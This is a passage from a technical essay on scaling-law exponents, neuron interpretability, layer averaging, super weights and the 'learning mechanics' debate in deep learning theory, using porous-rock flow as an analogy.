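Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data more like language, moving from sequences that copied only the pair frequencies of English web text to text generated by small transformers, and finally to real web text. The parameter exponent fell from 0.98 for the pair-frequency sequences to 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text from a two-layer one. The data exponent stayed close to 0.5. For real text, the parameter exponent was about 0.35 with standard scaling and 0.5 with μP, though these runs also differed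 in context length and batch size.

The results for real text also roughly test superposition. With standard scaling, the widths ranged from 64 to 2,048 while the depth stayed at two layers. Most of the parameters in such small models are in the table that assigns a vector to each token, so the parameter count grows only a little faster than the width. A reducible loss proportional to 1/m would then give a parameter exponent above 0.8, more than twice the observed 0.35. The comparison isn't decisive, because the 1/m law may hold only for larger models.

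### Fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that the exponents of current language models hardly depend on the text. They propose

L = a/t^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + E

Here t is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. On this view, changing the data or the architecture changes a, b and c but not the exponents. The term c/ℓ arises because the layers make independent errors that partly average out. If the layers were small steps along a smooth path, this part of the loss would fall like 1/ℓ³. For a given number of parameters N, the best width and depth both grow like N^(1/3), so the exponent for parameters is also one third.

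The exponent for time comes from the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, the network has to make the differences between scores large, and the gradient shrinks as they grow. Let z be the typical size of the scores. If the reducible loss is proportional to 1/z, gradient flow gives

dz/dt ∝ 1/z²

so z grows like t^(1/3) and the loss falls like t^(−1/3). When Liu and Gore fitted the time exponent freely for four Pythia models, they obtained values between 0.31 and 0.37. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found scores growing with exponents close to one third in some attention heads, but not in the layer that produces the next-token probabilities.

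If every training step uses new text, the amount of text is roughly proportional to t, so the exponent for data should also be one third. This prediction contradicts the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which the exponent depends on the text.

### What could decide between the derivations

Some of these derivations are compatible, because they concern different resources. A network could lose accuracy both because its training text reveals only short dependencies and because its vectors overlap. For the amount of data, however, the predictions conflict, and so do the measurements:

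| Data and networks | Exponent for data | Floor included in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Cagnetta and colleagues) | 0.15 to 0.16 | no |
| TinyStories (Cagnetta and colleagues) | 0.15 to 0.18 | no |
| Hoffmann's models, original fit | 0.28 | yes |
| Hoffmann's models, later fit | 0.37 | yes |
| Web text, two-layer transformers (Barkeshli and colleagues) | 0.51 | yes |
| Random walks (Barkeshli and colleagues) | 0.75 | yes |

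Part of the disagreement may come from the last column. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the loss itself on logarithmic axes, which treats the floor E as zero. The slope for the reducible loss, L − E, is larger by a factor of L/(L − E). If the floor were half the loss, an exponent of 0.185 would become 0.37. Their prediction could still hold after this correction, because they estimated γ in the same way, so γ would increase too. But their exponents can't be compared directly with one third.

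The same problem affects the quanta hypothesis. When Barkeshli and colleagues included a floor in refitting the Pythia losses that Michaud and colleagues had used, the exponent nearly doubled. This changes the expected slope for the group sizes from −1.08 to about −1.16, which is closer to the measured −1.24.

There may not be a single exponent to derive. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the results from Hoffmann's group separately for each model size, the exponent for the amount of training data mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. These separate fits had about a sixth of the squared error of the usual formula, which uses one exponent for all sizes, but they also had many more adjustable constants.

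Liu and Gore suggest that both sides could be right at different stages. Early in training, a network's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the text. Later the predictions become concentrated, and the exponent approaches one third. A longer series of runs on one collection of text, with a floor included in every fit, could show whether the exponent changes this way.

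A more direct test is to train the same networks on different texts. Cagnetta and colleagues predict different exponents for texts with different γ/β, while Liu and Gore predict that only the coefficients change. For the eight smallest datasets, the observed exponents ranged from 0.173 to 0.185 for TinyStories and from 0.147 to 0.161 for WikiText. This supports the prediction that exponents depend on the text, but the ranges overlap when all twelve TinyStories datasets are included, and these networks may still have been in the early stage.

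Experimenters can also change one proposed cause at a time. Cutting a text into blocks of 20 tokens and shuffling the blocks would remove most longer dependencies. If the horizon determines the loss, networks trained on the original and the shuffled text should improve at about the same rate until the horizon reaches 20 tokens, after which only those trained on the original should keep improving as before. To test superposition, experimenters could change how much the vectors overlap while keeping the text and the width the same. Liu and colleagues have done this in their small model, and it changed the exponent.

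## Trained networks and the conditions for averaging

We can predict the average flow through sand because there are many pores, each carries little of the water, and distant pores are nearly unrelated. Most of the network limits so far start from random, independent weights, which meet similar conditions automatically. Training changes the weights, so we have to check by measurement whether a trained language model meets the conditions.

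Two formulas show what can go wrong. Suppose we average n parts that fluctuate equally strongly, and every pair of parts has correlation r. The average then fluctuates as much as an average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent parts. For 1,000 parts and a correlation of 0.01, this number is 91, and adding more parts can never raise it above 100. If the parts are independent but their fluctuations have unequal sizes cᵢ, the effective number is

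(Σcᵢ)²/Σcᵢ²

When one of 1,000 parts is a thousand times as large as each of the others, the 1,000 parts count as only four.

### Neurons as the parts

The obvious parts of sand are its pores, but in a transformer we could choose neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Many interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, had stopped treating neurons as the basic parts because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so researchers trained other networks to separate the features.

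*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two poles. An audit of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these figures preliminary. They depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what we regard as a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

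Two studies from November 2026 support this view with experiments. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used a model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several important ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. For example, one neuron adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

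There also seem to be enough active neurons for averaging. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The paper presents this rise as a challenge to Cammarata, since a model with so many active neurons is hard to understand one neuron at a time, but a larger number is an advantage for averaging.

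A neuron can be a well-defined part with a clear function without being comparable to other neurons. Replacing one pore with another of similar shape barely changes the flow, but a neuron for "John" can't replace a neuron for closing brackets. Cammarata also found that neurons in image models become more specialized as the models grow. Where a small network has one neuron for all cars, a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. In the mean-field limit, by contrast, a wider network contains more neurons drawn from the same distribution. If neurons keep specializing as networks widen, that distribution keeps changing, and a law measured at one width may not hold at another.

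### How training links the weights

Gradient descent begins to link the weights of different layers at the first step, because the gradient for a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the others. The earlier two-weight network, with output u = aw and target 2, shows how:

da/dt = (2 − u)w, dw/dt = (2 − u)a

While the output is too low, a positive w increases the weight a and a negative w decreases it, so the two weights tend to end up with the same sign.

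Suppose that in the wide version with 10,000 neurons, a and w each start at 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, so the correlation between incoming and outgoing weights is initially zero. If the network divides its output by the number of neurons, training raises the correlation to 0.89. Shuffling the outgoing weights among the neurons would then leave each layer with exactly the same weights but reduce the size of the output from 2 to about 0.02. A macrostate that describes each layer separately would therefore miss what the network has learned.

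If the network divides by the square root of the number of neurons instead, the correlation rises only to 0.02. But it produces the entire output, because it adds a small contribution of the same sign at each of the 10,000 neurons. Dependence that looks negligible for any single pair of weights can therefore determine the macroscopic result.

In transformers, training can link particular attention heads in different layers. An induction circuit, for example, continues a repeated sequence. If "Art" followed "Prior" earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Art" after the next "Prior". A head in one layer records which token came before each position, and a head in a later layer uses this record to find the earlier "Prior" and copy what followed it. Neither head can do this alone, so treating the two layers as independent samples would leave out the mechanism.

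### Layers whose errors partly cancel

Dependence between whole layers might still be weak enough for averaging. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns a token's vector in the residual stream. In the model Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers turn it by similar, much smaller angles. This pattern held for 99.6 per cent of tokens, and the exceptions were usually the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each middle layer makes a smaller change, and the updates from neighbouring layers are weakly correlated.

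They conclude that most layers make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel. Liu and Gore explain the 1/ℓ term in the loss the same way. Each of the ℓ layers adds an independent error of size 1/ℓ, so the total error is about 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives the 1/ℓ term. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted about 200 results from Hoffmann's models and obtained an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth.

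Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer teacher, to see what other mechanisms would produce. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, a vector moved along a smooth path, and the students' exponent approached 3 after enough training. When each layer had independent weights, the exponent stayed close to 1, and the students' updates resembled those in language models. The researchers say they can't rule out another mechanism with the same signature. Weak correlation between updates also doesn't prove that errors are independent, as the correlation of 0.02 in the wide network shows.

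The layers depend on one another to different degrees. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B while it processed mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed much more than skipping one in the second half did, although layers in the second half mattered just as much for predicting the next token. Layers in the second half also changed the residual stream less, apart from the last few. So the second half comes closer to a collection of independent parts.

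Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallower Qwen model to those of a deeper, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This supports a basic assumption of the deep limits, that we can describe a layer by the fraction of the network that comes before it.

A single law that holds across all of a network's layers is harder to defend. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the representation of "The Space Needle", then restored the residual stream at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it helped recover the answer in two separate groups of layers, one that seems to retrieve facts about the building and a later one that extracts the city. Errors could average out within each group even though the groups do different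 jobs.

### A single weight that matters

In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that several language models have a handful of activations up to 100,000 times as large as the others. Setting a few of these to zero in a model with 7 billion parameters ruined its predictions, but setting them to their average values did almost no harm, because they hardly change from one text to another.

Later that year, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found an even more extreme case in Llama-7B. When they set one weight to zero, the model could no longer write meaningful text, and its accuracy on a set of standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights made little difference. They called the critical weight a super weight and showed that it creates one of the very large activations.

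*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the damage in two models of the OLMo family, but found that zeroing the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it was harmless. The largest weights in the Qwen model were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so size alone doesn't make a weight critical. The Qwen and Gemma models could still have a critical weight among their smaller ones, which the test didn't remove.

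A crack can dominate the flow through rock in a similar way. For a given pressure gradient, the flow through a crack of width b between flat walls is proportional to b³/12. If the crack runs through a block of rock one metre thick with permeability K, it carries

b³/(12K)

times as much water as the solid rock, with b in metres and K in m². For a permeability of 10⁻¹² m², close to that of Berea sandstone, a crack half a millimetre wide carries ten times as much water as the rest of the block. Sealing it would reduce the flow by about 90 per cent. A sample of the rock that happened to miss the crack would give no warning of this, however many pores it contained.

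Engineers can still model such a block by describing the crack separately and averaging over the rest, as Arbogast and colleagues did for a network of cracks. A macroscopic law might treat the large activations similarly, including them as fixed numbers because they are nearly constant. Their size alone needn't make the average unpredictable. A super weight is also fixed once training ends, but a theory of training would still have to predict when such weights form, and an average over billions of weights is unlikely to show this.

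### A law for the error at each layer

These conditions matter most if trained models have macroscopic laws to explain. One candidate comes from He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They use the fact that every token has a number in the model's vocabulary. At each layer, they fit a linear formula that predicts the number of the next token from the vector in the residual stream. Their measure of error is the share of the variation that the formula leaves unexplained:

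PR = Σ(x − x̂)²/Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is the number of the actual next token, x̂ is the prediction and x̄ is the average of all the x's. They find that each layer multiplies this error by about the same factor ρ:

PRₗ ≈ ρ^(l−1) PR₁

where l is the layer. The law held for GPT-1, GPT-2, and various Llama, Mistral and phi models, as well as for RWKV and Mamba, which replace ordinary attention with other mechanisms. The models had between 117 million and 14 billion parameters. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell almost in a straight line, with correlations of about −0.98 or stronger. In Pythia-1B, the law was absent before training and appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 steps.

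But the result depends on how the tokens are numbered and which text is used. Token numbers are labels, and the law became much less clear when He and Su shuffled them. The usual method of building a vocabulary starts with short pieces and adds common combinations first, so common tokens tend to have lower numbers. The formula may therefore partly measure how well a layer predicts whether the next token is common. He and Su also tried eight text collections and usually reported the one that gave each model the strongest correlation. With one of the others, RedPajama, the error still fell but no longer followed the law clearly.

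A high correlation also doesn't prove that the error falls by a constant factor. For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so the error falls by only 7 per cent over the 12 layers. Over such a small range, multiplying by the same factor at every layer gives almost the same curve as subtracting the same amount, and the two curves never differ by more than 0.1 per cent.

The law is consistent with the 1/ℓ term in the loss because ρ describes the layers within one model, while the 1/ℓ term compares separately trained models. If ρ were the same in every model, the error would fall exponentially as we add layers. But He and Su found that ρ is closer to 1 in larger models, so each layer reduces the error by a smaller fraction.

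Other measurements do not show equal progress at every layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the directions in the residual stream that carry information about the next token. The similarity between these directions at different layers rises, levels off and then falls, which defines three phases. In two models with 32 billion parameters, a fitted linear readout from the first layer ranked the model's final choice first about 20 per cent of the time. He and Su's law leaves out the input to the first layer, so it doesn't describe this early gain.

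Nobody has derived ρ from the architecture and the data, and He and Su list how it depends on them as an open question. For now, their law is phenomenological, as Darcy's was before homogenization. The law failed for T5, a model trained to restore missing stretches of text, so a derivation would have to explain why the training task matters.

### How components respond to new data

Permeability measures how strongly a medium responds to a small push. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar coefficient for parts of a network, where the push is a small change in the data, such as replacing a fraction h of the training text with computer code.

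They imagine that the weights fluctuate around their trained values, with a probability proportional to e^(−nβL), where L is the loss, n the number of examples and β a number that sets the strength of the fluctuations. An extra term keeps the weights close to the trained ones. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over the fluctuations. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

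where the derivative is taken at h = 0, ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old, and Cov is the covariance under the original fluctuations. So we can calculate the response to new data without retraining the network.

A single weight shows why this works. Let its loss be L = ½kw², and suppose the new data add ΔL = −w, which favors larger w. The average of w then moves from 0 to h/k. Without this change, the variance of w is 1/(nβk). If φ = w, both sides of the formula equal 1/(nβk). With a smaller k, the weight fluctuates more and also moves further when the data change.

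Baker and colleagues applied this to a small transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. For each head, φ was the rise in loss when only that head's weights moved. They calculated how each head responded to many individual tokens, then looked for patterns shared across heads. The strongest was nearly the same in every head and mainly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second.

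In all four networks, trained from different starting weights, the next pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. It accounted for only 1.8 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second. An average over all the heads would keep the shared response to word boundaries and lose most of the information about the circuit.

The formula is a mathematical identity, so these results don't test it, but the measured responses are informative. Baker and colleagues had to estimate them by sampling the fluctuations separately for each head, and they describe the quality of this sampling as their main limitation. This method has no equivalent of the cell problem, which gives a rock's permeability from one representative piece. But *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found that responses in a model with 14 million parameters form clusters for hundreds of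 patterns in text, and that this structure persists in models of other sizes. If the responses change predictably with model size, they would be a good target for a derivation.

### Renormalization as a tool for interpretability

Networks have structure at many levels, so renormalization, which removes detail in repeated rounds, might suit them better than a single average. In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab showed that the layers of one early type of deep network can carry out such rounds, with each layer giving a coarser description than the last. More recently, Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob proposed using renormalization to organize the features inside a network by scale.

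Jessica Howard and colleagues worked out a concrete case in 2024 for Gaussian process regression, a method that also describes certain infinitely wide networks. Its kernel, which says how similar two inputs are, is a sum of patterns:

k(x, x′) = Σ λⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x′)

A pattern with a small λ is too weak to learn from the available data. For two different training examples, the contributions of many such patterns tend to cancel. When we compare an example with itself, every contribution is positive, and together they add about Σλⱼ. Random noise in the targets would have the same effect. So we can remove the unlearnable patterns if we raise the assumed noise variance δ to

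δ′ = δ + Σλⱼ

where the sum runs over the patterns we removed. As in the layered wall, the form of the equations stays the same while a coefficient changes. Howard and colleagues also treat corrections to the Gaussian case, for which the added noise depends on the input.

This works because the λ's put the patterns in order. A trained language model has no such ordering, and its neurons have no positions we could use to decide which ones to merge. The specialization that Cammarata describes might supply an order. If a large network has several neurons for particular cars and a smaller one has a single neuron for all cars, merging the specialized neurons would be one round of coarse-graining. We could test this by checking whether the merged network makes the same errors as the smaller one.

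### The dispute over learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics". It would describe training through aggregate statistics and make quantitative predictions about average behaviour. They compare it to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of mechanisms inside particular networks, to biology. They think the two fields should support each other. A theory of training could explain how circuits form, and interpretability researchers could find phenomena for the theory to explain.

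Critics reply that learning mechanics will not reveal the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. This is a serious limitation, because two models with the same loss can behave differently in rare situations, just as two blocks of rock can have the same permeability but different pores. Studying a network's individual parts can help. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that studying neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received additional training.

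Simon and colleagues accept the limitation. They argue that a theory has to leave out detail to be useful, and compare a complete description to a map as large as the world. They also want to specify where the theory stops applying. This answers the objection if learning mechanics is one theory among several, but the title *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* then sounds broader than the programme.

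The critics also complain that the theory has had little practical use. Most of its results explain regularities that experimenters had already found. They accept the transfer of learning rates from small networks to large ones as an exception, but point out that engineers can also find the scaling rules by experiment or from very simple models. Simon and colleagues reply that theory already helps engineers allocate computation, choose optimizers and trace a model's outputs to its training data. They add that steam engines came before thermodynamics, which later explained much more than engines.

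An explanation can also lead to useful tools even if it is wrong. The critics note that simple models of superposition led to widely used interpretability tools, including the networks that separate features. Yet Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for some of the neurons that inspired those tools. Conversely, a correct derivation may not be needed in practice, since engineers managed for a century without a derivation of Darcy's law.

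Some defenders of deep learning theory think its weak connection to large models shows that the missing theory concerns the data rather than the learning process. A 2016 experiment supports part of this view. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, even though nothing learned from such labels helps with new images. A theory of how well networks handle new data therefore has to take their training data into account.

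But the network matters too. In the experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues, transformers learned random walks more slowly than simple counting would, an effect that a theory based only on the data would miss. Making the data more like language also lowered the exponent for parameters, so a theory based only on the network would be incomplete as well.
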